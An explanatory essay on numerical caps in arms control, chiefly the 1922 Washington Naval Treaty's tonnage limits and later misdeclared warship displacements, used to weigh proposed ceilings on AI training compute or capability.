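# Quantitative caps in arms control and ceilings on AI compute or capability

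## What a quantitative cap is and what it has to do

A quantitative cap is a numerical limit below which a technology remains permitted. Governments have agreed caps on warships and nuclear tests, and legislators, researchers and some AI companies now propose them for artificial intelligence. Caps suit technologies that states refuse to give up because, unlike a ban, a cap lets them keep the weapon. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed past agreements in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). It judged a weapon's military value to be the strongest influence on whether states want restraint, and observed that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective.

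A weight limit on a bridge works the same way. The road authority posts a limit of 40 tonnes, most lorries cross as before, and only the heaviest must find another route. The engineers are worried about strain on the girders, but nobody can measure that from an approaching lorry, so the authority limits weight, which any weighbridge can measure. Weight here is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a rule limits because nobody can directly measure the thing that matters. The proxy is imperfect, since a 38-tonne lorry with its load on two axles may strain the bridge more than a 42-tonne lorry that spreads its load over six.

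The same 40-tonne figure can be used in other kinds of rule. Drivers of heavier lorries might have to stop, report their load and perhaps accept an inspection before crossing. The figure is then a trigger threshold, above which duties such as reporting or testing begin but nothing is forbidden. Hauliers might instead be free to own and drive lorries of any weight at home but promise not to sell one above 40 tonnes to anybody across the river. The figure is then a transfer threshold, above which a state agrees not to export an item that it may itself build and keep. A ban, such as closing the bridge to all lorries, needs no number.

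Arms agreements have set numerical limits on what states possess, test and export. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships and other large warships, measured in standard displacement, which is a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests with a yield equivalent to more than 150,000 tons of TNT. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which a group of exporting governments set up in 1987, limits exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

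Only the first two are caps in the strict sense. The missile regime sets a threshold for transfers, and member governments may build and keep missiles far above it. Its history is good evidence about whether suppliers can slow the spread of a technology, but weak evidence about whether states will restrain their own arsenals.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply whether the object under limit is a battleship or an AI model.

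1. What does the number stand for? On the bridge, tonnes stand for strain. If the link between the two weakens, everybody can obey the sign while the bridge cracks.

2. How do the parties define it? Forty tonnes empty and forty tonnes laden are different rules, and so are forty tonnes with and without the trailer. CNAS counts clarity about what is permitted among the essential conditions of successful arms control. A number looks clear, but it is only as clear as the instructions for counting.

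3. Who measures it, and how much doubt will the others accept? Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks of early 1963 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a seismologist. Each expressed how much uncertainty a government was willing to live with, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

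4. What do designers do just under it? Hauliers order lorries of 39.9 tonnes and put their ingenuity into whatever the weighbridge does not register. A cap redirects engineering effort, sometimes towards things its authors would have liked even less.

5. How does it change, and how does it end? Engineers may reinforce the bridge, or a new kind of lorry may make the old figure pointless, and somebody needs the authority to repaint the sign. CNAS notes that some agreements worked only for a period, until technology or politics moved and they collapsed.

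### Training compute, and why lawmakers count it

For AI, the number lawmakers have used most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers feed it text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measure the error and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Each round takes a great many additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, and each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

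*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (George Washington Journal of Law & Technology) compares the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. A thousand chips running for one month reach the same total as a hundred chips running for ten months. Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. By the same conversion, 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models in 2023, would take the laptop 300,000 years.

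Most of the operations have traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general body of text. In post-training, developers then refine the model to follow instructions, use tools or work through problems in steps. Published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and post-training, although some laws count more than that.

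Training with more compute tends to produce a better model. A model with more parameters can store finer patterns, more text gives it more patterns to store, and both increase the number of operations. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, formulas in which prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual gains. Developers acted on the general pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

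Lawmakers worry about what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control, and they would like to know this before the model exists. The amount of compute can be estimated that early because a developer must budget for it, and an outsider can check the total afterwards from cloud companies' billing records, which count chip-hours. Compute is also expensive enough that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Tests of ability are closer to the real concern, but they come after the developer has spent the money, no standard method exists, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

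A compute threshold can miss dangerous models that need little compute. Developers have trained specialised models of biology and chemistry on far less compute than a large language model needs. When researchers set one drug-discovery tool to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. For such reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". That recommendation does not carry over to ceilings, because a ceiling that catches a harmless model bars everyone from building it, rather than just requiring the developer to write an unnecessary report.

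### How far the relation holds in 2025 and 2026

At any one moment, compute and capability still appear strongly related. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models on six tests. For each test, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. This score rises steadily with compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test. The relation is less consistent before post-training, when models with more compute quite often score below models with less.

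A cap also depends on the relation staying stable over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. The curve held to within two percentage points on four of the six tests, but in mathematics newer models kept scoring above it with the same compute. The four stable results offer only limited reassurance, because the periods compared were mostly three months long and all the models had parameters that anyone can download.

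Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a longer view. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and then modelled a system's position on it as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP (with a natural logarithm), k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained by one recipe, so that compute was the main thing that differed. The average was 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, roughly two thirds of the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its successor GPT-5.

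The problem for a cap is the term b, which rose by about 0.3 units a year among leading models. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. On the central estimate, a developer needs about one-sixth as much compute each year for the same result. Frontier capability as a whole rose by about 0.55 units a year, so at face value a freeze on training compute would leave more than half of the annual progress in place.

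These figures are very uncertain. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and the plausible range for the yearly saving runs from none to fiftyfold. The figures also do not necessarily conflict with the stable curves of Zhang and colleagues. A sixfold yearly saving is about 1.6-fold per quarter, which may be too small to show up when researchers compare one quarter's models with the next quarter's.

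GPT-5 is the clearest case of the link between training compute and capability weakening. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, from outside OpenAI, that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks after a smaller final training run. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive, so developers could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches what had taken $200 million plus $2 million. By these estimates, a ceiling set between the compute used in the two models' final training runs would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger GPT-5.

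Epoch AI expected the anomaly to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. It also asked whether a large model's compute should count toward a small model's total when the large model writes the small one's training text. Any cap would have to settle this question.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist offered an alternative to compute. Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, gives the company's figures on a logarithmic scale where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.80. Perplexity has the advantage of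 reflecting better methods as well as more compute, but it does not capture post-training, and scores are hard to compare between developers who divide text into tokens differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's reported scores hardly change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

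A cap on training compute also misses capability gained after training. Models that reason at length before answering become more capable when users use more compute on each answer, without a new training run. Daley therefore argues that governments could monitor training compute in the near term but that it cannot serve as a permanent proxy for capability. He has in mind a trigger threshold, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and both continue building.

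### What a ceiling on AI would forbid

A ceiling goes further than Daley's agreement. A compute ceiling would prohibit training runs above a stated number of FLOP, declared or not, and would not restrict smaller runs. A capability ceiling would prohibit building or releasing systems that perform above a stated level on agreed tests, however little compute went into them. No state has adopted either, although the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on advanced AI.

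In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills to limit AI training. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bills would pause systems trained on more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee after the midterm elections of November 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10^25 threshold, but a developer who passes it may continue training and must meet testing and reporting requirements.

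The American bills pair this temporary ceiling with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, without setting a numerical threshold. A British bill would similarly prohibit systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the human authorities in charge, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Courts and regulators would have to decide which systems meet these definitions.

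The United States looks unlikely to pass binding AI rules for now. President Trump opposes them, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it would be hard at the present level of concern to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override his veto, even if Democrats won Congress by a wide margin.

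## The Washington Naval Treaty: limiting battleships by the ton

In 1922 the US Senate approved the Washington Naval Treaty, a binding cap on the country's strongest weapons, with only one vote against. About two years earlier, it had refused to let the United States join the League of Nations. The treaty set limits in tons on the capital ships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Capital ships were battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battlecruisers.

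### Three building programmes

The United States had the biggest programme under way, the 16 capital ships Congress had authorised in 1916. By the autumn of 1921 one was in service and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 per cent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain still had the largest navy, but many of its ships were ageing, and it had four very large new ones on order. Buckley estimates that if all three had finished their programmes, American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage would have been in a ratio of about 10:11:9 in 1928.

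None of the three could pay for this comfortably. Britain owed large war debts to American lenders, and Congress preferred paying down the national debt to buying battleships. Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister who had designed the eight-eight plan, admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was not up to a race with the United States. But Britain had already tried stopping alone. John Maurer, in the same collection, describes how it halted capital-ship construction after the war in the hope that the Americans would slow down too. They did not, and over the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to build again.

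### Hughes's offer, and why he counted tons

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, had wanted ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to a Kansas State University lecture on its work. Hughes proposed half those amounts, or 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan.

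His speech and plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), started from the existing fleets, including partly built ships. The United States would scrap all 15 of its unfinished capital ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million, along with its older battleships, a total of about 846,000 tons. Britain would scrap 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928. Nobody would start a new capital ship for ten years. The Spectator (1921) put the number of ships to be scrapped at 66, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

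Hughes's plan used capital-ship tonnage to measure the relative strength of whole navies. He told the delegates that, on his naval experts' advice, this was a fair measure because each navy's smaller vessels ought to be in proportion to its battleships. Tonnage was itself a proxy for the strength of the battleships, since guns, armour and engines are all heavy, and a designer who wants more of one without giving up another needs a heavier ship.

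Weight is also easy to calculate. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so an engineer who knows the shape of the hull and how deep it sits can work out what it weighs. The treaty therefore required each government to tell the others the length, beam, draught and displacement of every replacement ship. The next section examines whether those declarations were honest.

### Seventy per cent, and the Pacific bases

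Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, traces the figure to intelligence that included a confidential American war plan, which Tokyo obtained in 1920. From this intelligence the Japanese naval staff concluded that the US fleet would need at least a three-to-two superiority to advance into the western Pacific and win.

The ten percentage points mattered because they determined whether the United States would have a three-to-two advantage over Japan. If Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, the United States would have 1.43 times as much as Japan, just short of that ratio. At 60 per cent it would have 1.67 times as much, comfortably over. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, believed that both navies had made this calculation and that each insisted on its number because of it. He also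 objected on grounds of national honour, believing that a sovereign state was entitled to parity.

Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, overruled him. He had decided almost at once that Japan could not refuse, and he thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than the exact ratio. When he consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo, they called 70 per cent "absolutely mandatory" but then accepted less, because a failed conference would bring a building race that Japan would lose (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

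The Americans probably knew this, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables to the delegation. A reader's comment on *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history site Naval Gazing, describes instructions in which Tokyo expected to settle at 70 per cent but allowed 60 to save the treaty. The site's author agreed with the point, but this is thin evidence for the details. If the comment is right, Hughes could hold out for 60 with little fear of a walkout, though Kato might have accepted 60 on his own judgment anyway.

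Japan agreed to the treaty in return for Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110° east longitude, except those near Canada and those of Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies further west, so the freeze did not apply there. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups. Within these areas the three powers could not build new bases, add repair facilities or strengthen coastal defences, but they could replace worn-out equipment.

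A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards near where it fights. Without them, an American fleet 1.67 times as strong as Japan's on paper would have been considerably weaker by the time it reached the Philippines. In an April 1922 article reproduced in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), a naval critic argued that the quarrel over the ratio had hidden Japan's real objective and that Japan had won an unprecedented naval victory. That seems overstated, because Congress had shown little sign of paying to fortify the islands, so the United States was partly giving up fortifications it would never have built. But the critic was right that the ratio could not be judged without considering the bases.

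Japan also objected to scrapping the battleship Mutsu. Hughes had listed her as unfinished, but the Japanese pointed out that she had entered service a few weeks earlier, and schoolchildren had helped to pay for her. Japan kept Mutsu and gave up an older ship. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. The totals for all three countries rose by exactly 5 per cent, so the ratio did not change.

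### The limits

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals in standard displacement:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (replacement tonnage) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

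It also limited each ship individually:

| Type | Maximum tons | Largest gun | Limit on total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 16-inch | Yes |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 (two per country could reach 33,000) | 8-inch | Yes |
| Other warship | 10,000 | 8-inch | None |

At the limit of 35,000 tons per ship, the capital-ship totals allow 15 ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. At the limit of 27,000 tons per carrier, the carrier totals allow five each for the United States and Britain and three for Japan.

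The capital-ship totals applied to future replacements. In the meantime, each country kept the ships that the treaty listed by name, and their tonnages did not match the ratio. The initial British list came to 580,450 tons, against 500,650 for the United States. *Capital Ships*, a newspaper report from December 1921, explains that the negotiators treated unequal totals as equal in value because the British ships were less modern. A limit in tons could not make this adjustment for age by itself.

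Each navy had to scrap its surplus ships in two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, it had to make them incapable of fighting by removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control equipment (the instruments for aiming), torpedoes and radio, and either the side armour or the main engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets, though each country could keep only one target ship at a time. A retained ship could be replaced 20 years after completion, and its owner could generally lay the new keel after 17 years, but not before the ten-year building holiday ended. As exceptions, Britain could build two new battleships during the holiday, and France and Italy could start some replacements early.

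### Standard displacement

The weight of a warship changes every day as it burns fuel, fires shells and eats its stores, and navies had different conventions for which weight to quote. In December 1921 a newspaper report, *Smaller Navies*, gave the size of Britain's two planned battleships as 35,000 tons each by the British method and 37,000 by the American one. The Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922) reported from Washington that the conference's naval experts had agreed on a common measure of tonnage by early January.

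The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, in tons of 2,240 pounds. This was the weight of the finished ship with its engines, guns, full crew and everything it would carry to war, including ammunition, provisions, drinking water and stores, but excluding fuel and reserve feed water (spare fresh water that replaces losses from the boilers).

The obvious alternative was to count some of the fuel and water toward a ship's tonnage. Naval Gazing explains that the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. A navy that fought close to home, such as Italy's, needed less fuel and could have used the weight saved for guns and armour. Leaving out the fuel therefore helped the powers that needed range.

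Take two imaginary battleships, both at the limit:

| | Short-range ship | Long-range ship |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Fuel and reserve feed water | 3,000 tons | 7,000 tons |
| Full load | 38,000 tons | 42,000 tons |

Both ships are legal under the treaty. If the negotiators had instead capped full load at 38,000 tons, the short-range ship would have complied unchanged, but the long-range ship would have had to lose 4,000 tons. Its designers would have kept the fuel, since range is the reason for building it, and cut guns, armour and machinery.

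Standard displacement did not completely remove the penalty on long-range ships, because extra fuel requires tanks and a bigger hull, whose weight counts toward the limit. If the extra structure weighed 1,000 tons, the long-range ship would have 1,000 tons less for fighting equipment than its rival, compared with 5,000 tons less under the full-load rule.

No ship ever went to sea in this condition, so designers were working to a theoretical weight. A ton saved on the hull or boilers could be spent on armour, and anything they could classify as fuel or feed water did not count. Large warships had layers of compartments along their sides to absorb torpedo explosions, and these worked better with liquid in some of them. According to Naval Gazing, navies could keep the compartments dry most of the time and so avoid counting the liquid. A commenter there adds, without giving sources, that the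 Americans reclassified half the ammunition space in one class of cruiser as emergency reserves. Some such claims are hard to verify, but the practices they describe would all exploit the difference between a ship's legal weight and its weight in battle.

Designers also built up to the limit. Shortly before construction began on Britain's two new battleships, Rockwell and Heffernan wrote in *Professional Notes* that the ships would displace 35,000 tons and carry nine 16-inch guns, the maximum tonnage and caliber allowed. They expected the ships to be the most formidable afloat.

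### Where the competition went

Hughes had wanted to cap all warships. His plan gave the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers, destroyers and similar ships, and Japan 270,000, with a separate submarine allowance in the same ratio. France accepted its low battleship total only on condition that these smaller types remained unlimited. Britain would probably have blocked a cruiser cap anyway, since it wanted around 70 cruisers to protect its empire. The smaller ships went uncapped because governments refused to limit their numbers, not because cruisers were harder to weigh than battleships.

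The treaty limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The negotiators took this limit from an existing British class, the Hawkins, and it became the standard size for new cruisers. Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. The United States followed more slowly, and by the end of the decade had built eight cruisers of 10,000 tons, besides ten smaller ones left over from the 1916 programme. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill's conclusion that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. Costlow also cites Asada's judgment that Japan's heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than American ones, and that the Japanese navy intended them as substitutes for the battleships it could not have.

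The treaty also left a gap for small aircraft carriers. It defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft, so smaller ones did not legally count and a navy could build as many as it liked. Japan designed the small carrier Ryujo with this gap in mind, and the 1930 London treaty closed it.

The largest carriers were converted from capital ships that would otherwise have been scrapped. Article IX let each country save money by converting two such ships, of up to 33,000 tons each. The Americans turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and Kaga. The cap on battleships therefore helped create the large carriers that later displaced the battleship. In the 1970s, the arms control theorist Hedley Bull warned that American and Soviet limits on intercontinental nuclear weapons might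 likewise push effort into other systems.

The Lexington and Saratoga also show how an allowance for one purpose can serve another. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing capital ships and carriers for defence against aircraft and submarines, by strengthening decks or adding bulges along the hull. The Americans could not make effective carriers on 33,000 tons, so they used this allowance when converting the two ships. Each displaced about 36,000 tons, but for most of their careers the navy listed them at 33,000 with a note. On battleships, the extra deck armour also helped against shells falling steeply at long range, which Naval Gazing suggests the delegates had not noticed.

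### What the ton measured

Tonnage was a fairly good measure of heavy gunfire. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that if every heavy gun in the permitted fleets fired once, the shells would weigh about 135 tons for the United States, 143 for Britain and 77 for Japan. Japan's figure is 57 per cent of the American one, close to the 60 per cent in the treaty's tonnage ratio.

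Tonnage was a much cruder measure for comparing individual ships. The treaty lists the British battleship Malaya at 27,500 tons and the battlecruiser Renown at 26,500. Malaya had eight 15-inch guns, thick armour and a speed of about 24 knots. Renown had six such guns and thinner armour but could reach about 30 knots. Either could be the better ship, depending on the battle, and the 1,000-ton difference is almost no help in judging which.

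Other changes added almost no weight. As aiming equipment improved, ships could hit targets further away, provided their guns could tilt high enough. The United States at first thought the treaty barred it from raising the maximum elevation of old guns. Britain disagreed, and the United States eventually accepted its view, so old ships gained range within the same tonnage.

The treaty put almost no limits on aircraft. Hughes's plan deliberately left them out because a navy could readily adapt some types of commercial plane, so a limit on naval planes would have little effect. The treaty capped the weight of aircraft carriers but not the number or quality of the planes on board. It also did not limit crews or their training, although a well-drilled crew could make far better use of the same guns.

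### Ships scrapped and money saved

The United States disposed of 28 older capital ships, Britain 30 and Japan 13, by StrategyPage's count. Many were obsolete, and Britain had got rid of about two dozen before the treaty. The unfinished ships are better evidence of restraint. The United States had 15 under construction, completed two as battleships and two as carriers, and abandoned the other 11.

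The savings are harder to establish. According to Buckley, American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, and no historian has worked out the full account. Some of the money went into the two carriers and naval aviation, and the country had to buy new battleships in the late 1930s, which cost slightly more but were better ships. In Britain, the long building holiday badly damaged the private firms that built battleships. Admiral David Beatty had argued for continuing construction at a slower pace instead.

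Costlow thinks the treaty mostly ratified decisions that governments had already made for financial reasons. Kato Tomosaburo's remark that he wanted to scrap the eight-eight plan "when given a chance" supports this view. Maurer disagrees. The British and Americans had tried and failed to agree on naval limits in 1919, and Britain's decision to stop on its own had not slowed the American programme. I think Maurer is only partly right. Money explains why all three governments wanted to stop, but Britain's experience suggests that at least the United States would not have stopped without an agreement that bound the others.

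## Declared and actual tonnage: how the naval limits were checked and broken

The Washington treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, provided for declarations but gave no government the right to inspect another's ships. Governments had to detect false declarations themselves. For each replacement battleship or carrier, a power had to report the dates when it authorised the ship and laid the keel, along with the ship's dimensions and standard displacement (the weight without fuel or reserve feed water). It had to report the dimensions and displacement again on completion.

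Even this duty did not at first apply to cruisers, although the treaty limited them to 10,000 tons each. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended reporting to most smaller warships. Each party had to send the same particulars, plus the calibre of the largest gun, within a month of laying a keel and again within a month of completing the ship. An Anglo-German agreement of July 1937 required notice in advance. Each side had to report its building programme every year, and the details of large ships four months before work began.

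### Estimating weight from dimensions

Other navies could check a ship's declared weight against its declared dimensions. In November 1935 the German naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, notified the Admiralty of the new battleship Scharnhorst. According to the naval history blog Warshipsresearch (2025), he declared a standard displacement of 26,000 tons, a waterline length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a draught of 7.5 metres.

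An analyst could test those figures in three steps:

1. Multiply the dimensions. 226 × 30 × 7.5 gives 50,850 cubic metres, the volume of a box that would just enclose the underwater part of the hull.
2. Convert the volume to weight. A cubic metre of seawater weighs about 1.01 treaty tons, so the box would hold about 51,300 tons of water.
3. Ask how much of the box the ship fills. A hull tapers towards its ends, so it never fills all of it. At 26,000 tons Scharnhorst would fill 51 per cent, which is slim for a battleship but believable.

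The true draught was a metre deeper. At 8.5 metres, the box holds 58,100 tons, and a hull that fills 51 per cent of it weighs about 29,500 tons. The ship actually weighed 31,300 tons because its hull also filled slightly more of the box, about 54 per cent. An analyst who learned the true draught would therefore have found about two thirds of the excess, but would have needed the shape of the hull to find the rest.

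Length and beam are fairly easy to measure from a good photograph, but draught is under water and changes with the fuel load. NavWeaps gives the later battleship Bismarck a draught of 28.5 feet in standard condition and 32.8 feet fully loaded. Fuel and reserve water thus lawfully added more than four feet to her draught, while the German navy had understated it by only about two and a half feet. A spy who saw her floating deep could not have told how much of the depth was due to fuel.

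The German navy seems to have understood that the check was weak on displacement and draught. An internal note of February 1938, held by Harvard Law School, has one column each for length and beam, but separate "actual" and "notified" columns for displacement and draught. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by misreporting draught, and that anything larger would be increasingly obvious.

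### The ships that exceeded their declared weight

The best-known cases, in treaty tons, are these:

| Ship | Country | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorizia (Zara class) | Italy | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| Mogami | Japan | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% |
| Scharnhorst | Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The actual figures are less exact than they look. *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives the ship a standard displacement of 43,978 metric tons, or about 43,300 treaty tons, which would raise the excess to 24 per cent.

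Germany never signed the Washington treaty. The Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship* traces the 35,000-ton limit to that treaty, but Germany became subject to the limit through its June 1935 agreement with Britain. That agreement let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength if it kept to the existing treaty rules, and the 1937 agreement stated the 35,000-ton figure explicitly.

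Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, answered questions about these ships at Nuremberg in May 1946. In *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he did not dispute the breach but denied having planned it. He said the navy had expected to own very few battleships and wanted them to be hard to sink. According to Raeder, designers who had not built a heavy warship for many years kept adding internal bulkheads during construction, which increased the weight and draught. He regretted the deeper draught because the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade were shallow.

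Some of this is plausible, but it does not explain the declarations. The tribunal's transcript for 27 November 1945, published by the history site PHDN, records that the February 1938 note also listed a larger ship at 56,200 tons actual and 46,850 notified. Raeder's own lawyer said the ships after the first four were still only plans. Construction overruns cannot explain a 20 per cent gap on a ship nobody had started to build, and it would be odd for three designs to overrun by almost the same proportion.

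Scharnhorst was lawful at her actual weight of 31,300 tons because the limit was 35,000, and Raeder testified that Germany did not exceed its total allowance before the war. Bismarck broke the limit on individual ships, though the 1937 agreement allowed a party to exceed it on grounds of national security if it notified the other. In both cases Germany withheld information that Britain would have used to design its own ships.

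Italy's Gorizia exceeded the cruiser limit by almost 1,700 tons, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Much of the weight was armour. The Italian navy built a better-protected ship than it had announced, which is hard to explain as a design error.

Japan declared the cruiser Mogami at 8,500 tons when her designers were already working to about 9,500, and she then exceeded the design, coming out at about 11,200. The London treaty capped Japan's total tonnage of light cruisers, which left about 51,000 tons for new ships. Four cruisers declared at 8,500 tons and two at 8,450 used 50,900 of that. At their real weight only four would have fitted, so the low figure gained Japan extra ships as well as bigger ones. Warshipsresearch (2017) puts Mogami's actual displacement at 13,670 tons, which probably includes fuel.

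Japan's older Myoko class, officially 10,000 tons, looks more like an accidental overrun. Common estimates put the ships about 1,000 tons over, after the naval staff insisted on more armament than the original design carried. But Japan kept declaring 10,000 tons after learning the ships were heavier, and other navies had no way to tell a miscalculation from a lie.

### British and American practice

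Naval Gazing notes that basically all the battleships designed under the treaties, including British and American ones, were overweight when they entered service. By then the war had ended the limits, but before the war both navies had accepted weaker ships to stay within them. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the Admiralty at first believed that a battleship with 16-inch guns and the other qualities it wanted could not be built on 35,000 tons. Studies in 1937 and 1938 showed that it was just possible, with compromises. The Admiralty would not have needed those compromises if it had been prepared to misreport the draught.

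The Americans stretched the rules when they used the 3,000-ton rebuilding allowance to justify the extra weight of the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty granted that allowance for "existing tonnage" and for ships a power had retained, so applying it to two carriers converted from unfinished battlecruisers was a generous reading. The claim had at least some basis in the text, though, and the ships exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by 9 per cent, about half of Bismarck's percentage excess.

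Japan used the same allowance more conventionally. Osprey's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* recounts how, from 1924, the navy thickened the decks and underwater protection of its old Kongo-class battlecruisers but left their engines unchanged, as the rules required, which made the ships slower. The navy that produced Mogami had therefore also accepted a loss of performance to stay within the treaty.

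Japan lawfully prepared the cruiser Mogami for larger guns once the limits ended. She carried 6.1-inch guns, the largest the London treaty allowed on light cruisers, but a commenter on Naval Gazing points out that her turret openings were the right size for 8-inch mountings. By October 1942, the US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) listed her with ten 8-inch guns. The calibre limit applied to the guns a ship carried, and measuring her hull could not have revealed how easily they could be replaced.

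### What other navies knew

Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* reports that British codebreakers read 397 messages between the delegations and their capitals, and had almost completely penetrated the Japanese codes. The two telegrams it reproduces concern bargaining positions, such as how firmly Japan would insist on 70 per cent of American cruiser strength. Diplomats had no reason to cable the true weight of a cruiser. Codebreaking helped Britain negotiate the limits, but there is little sign that it helped check them.

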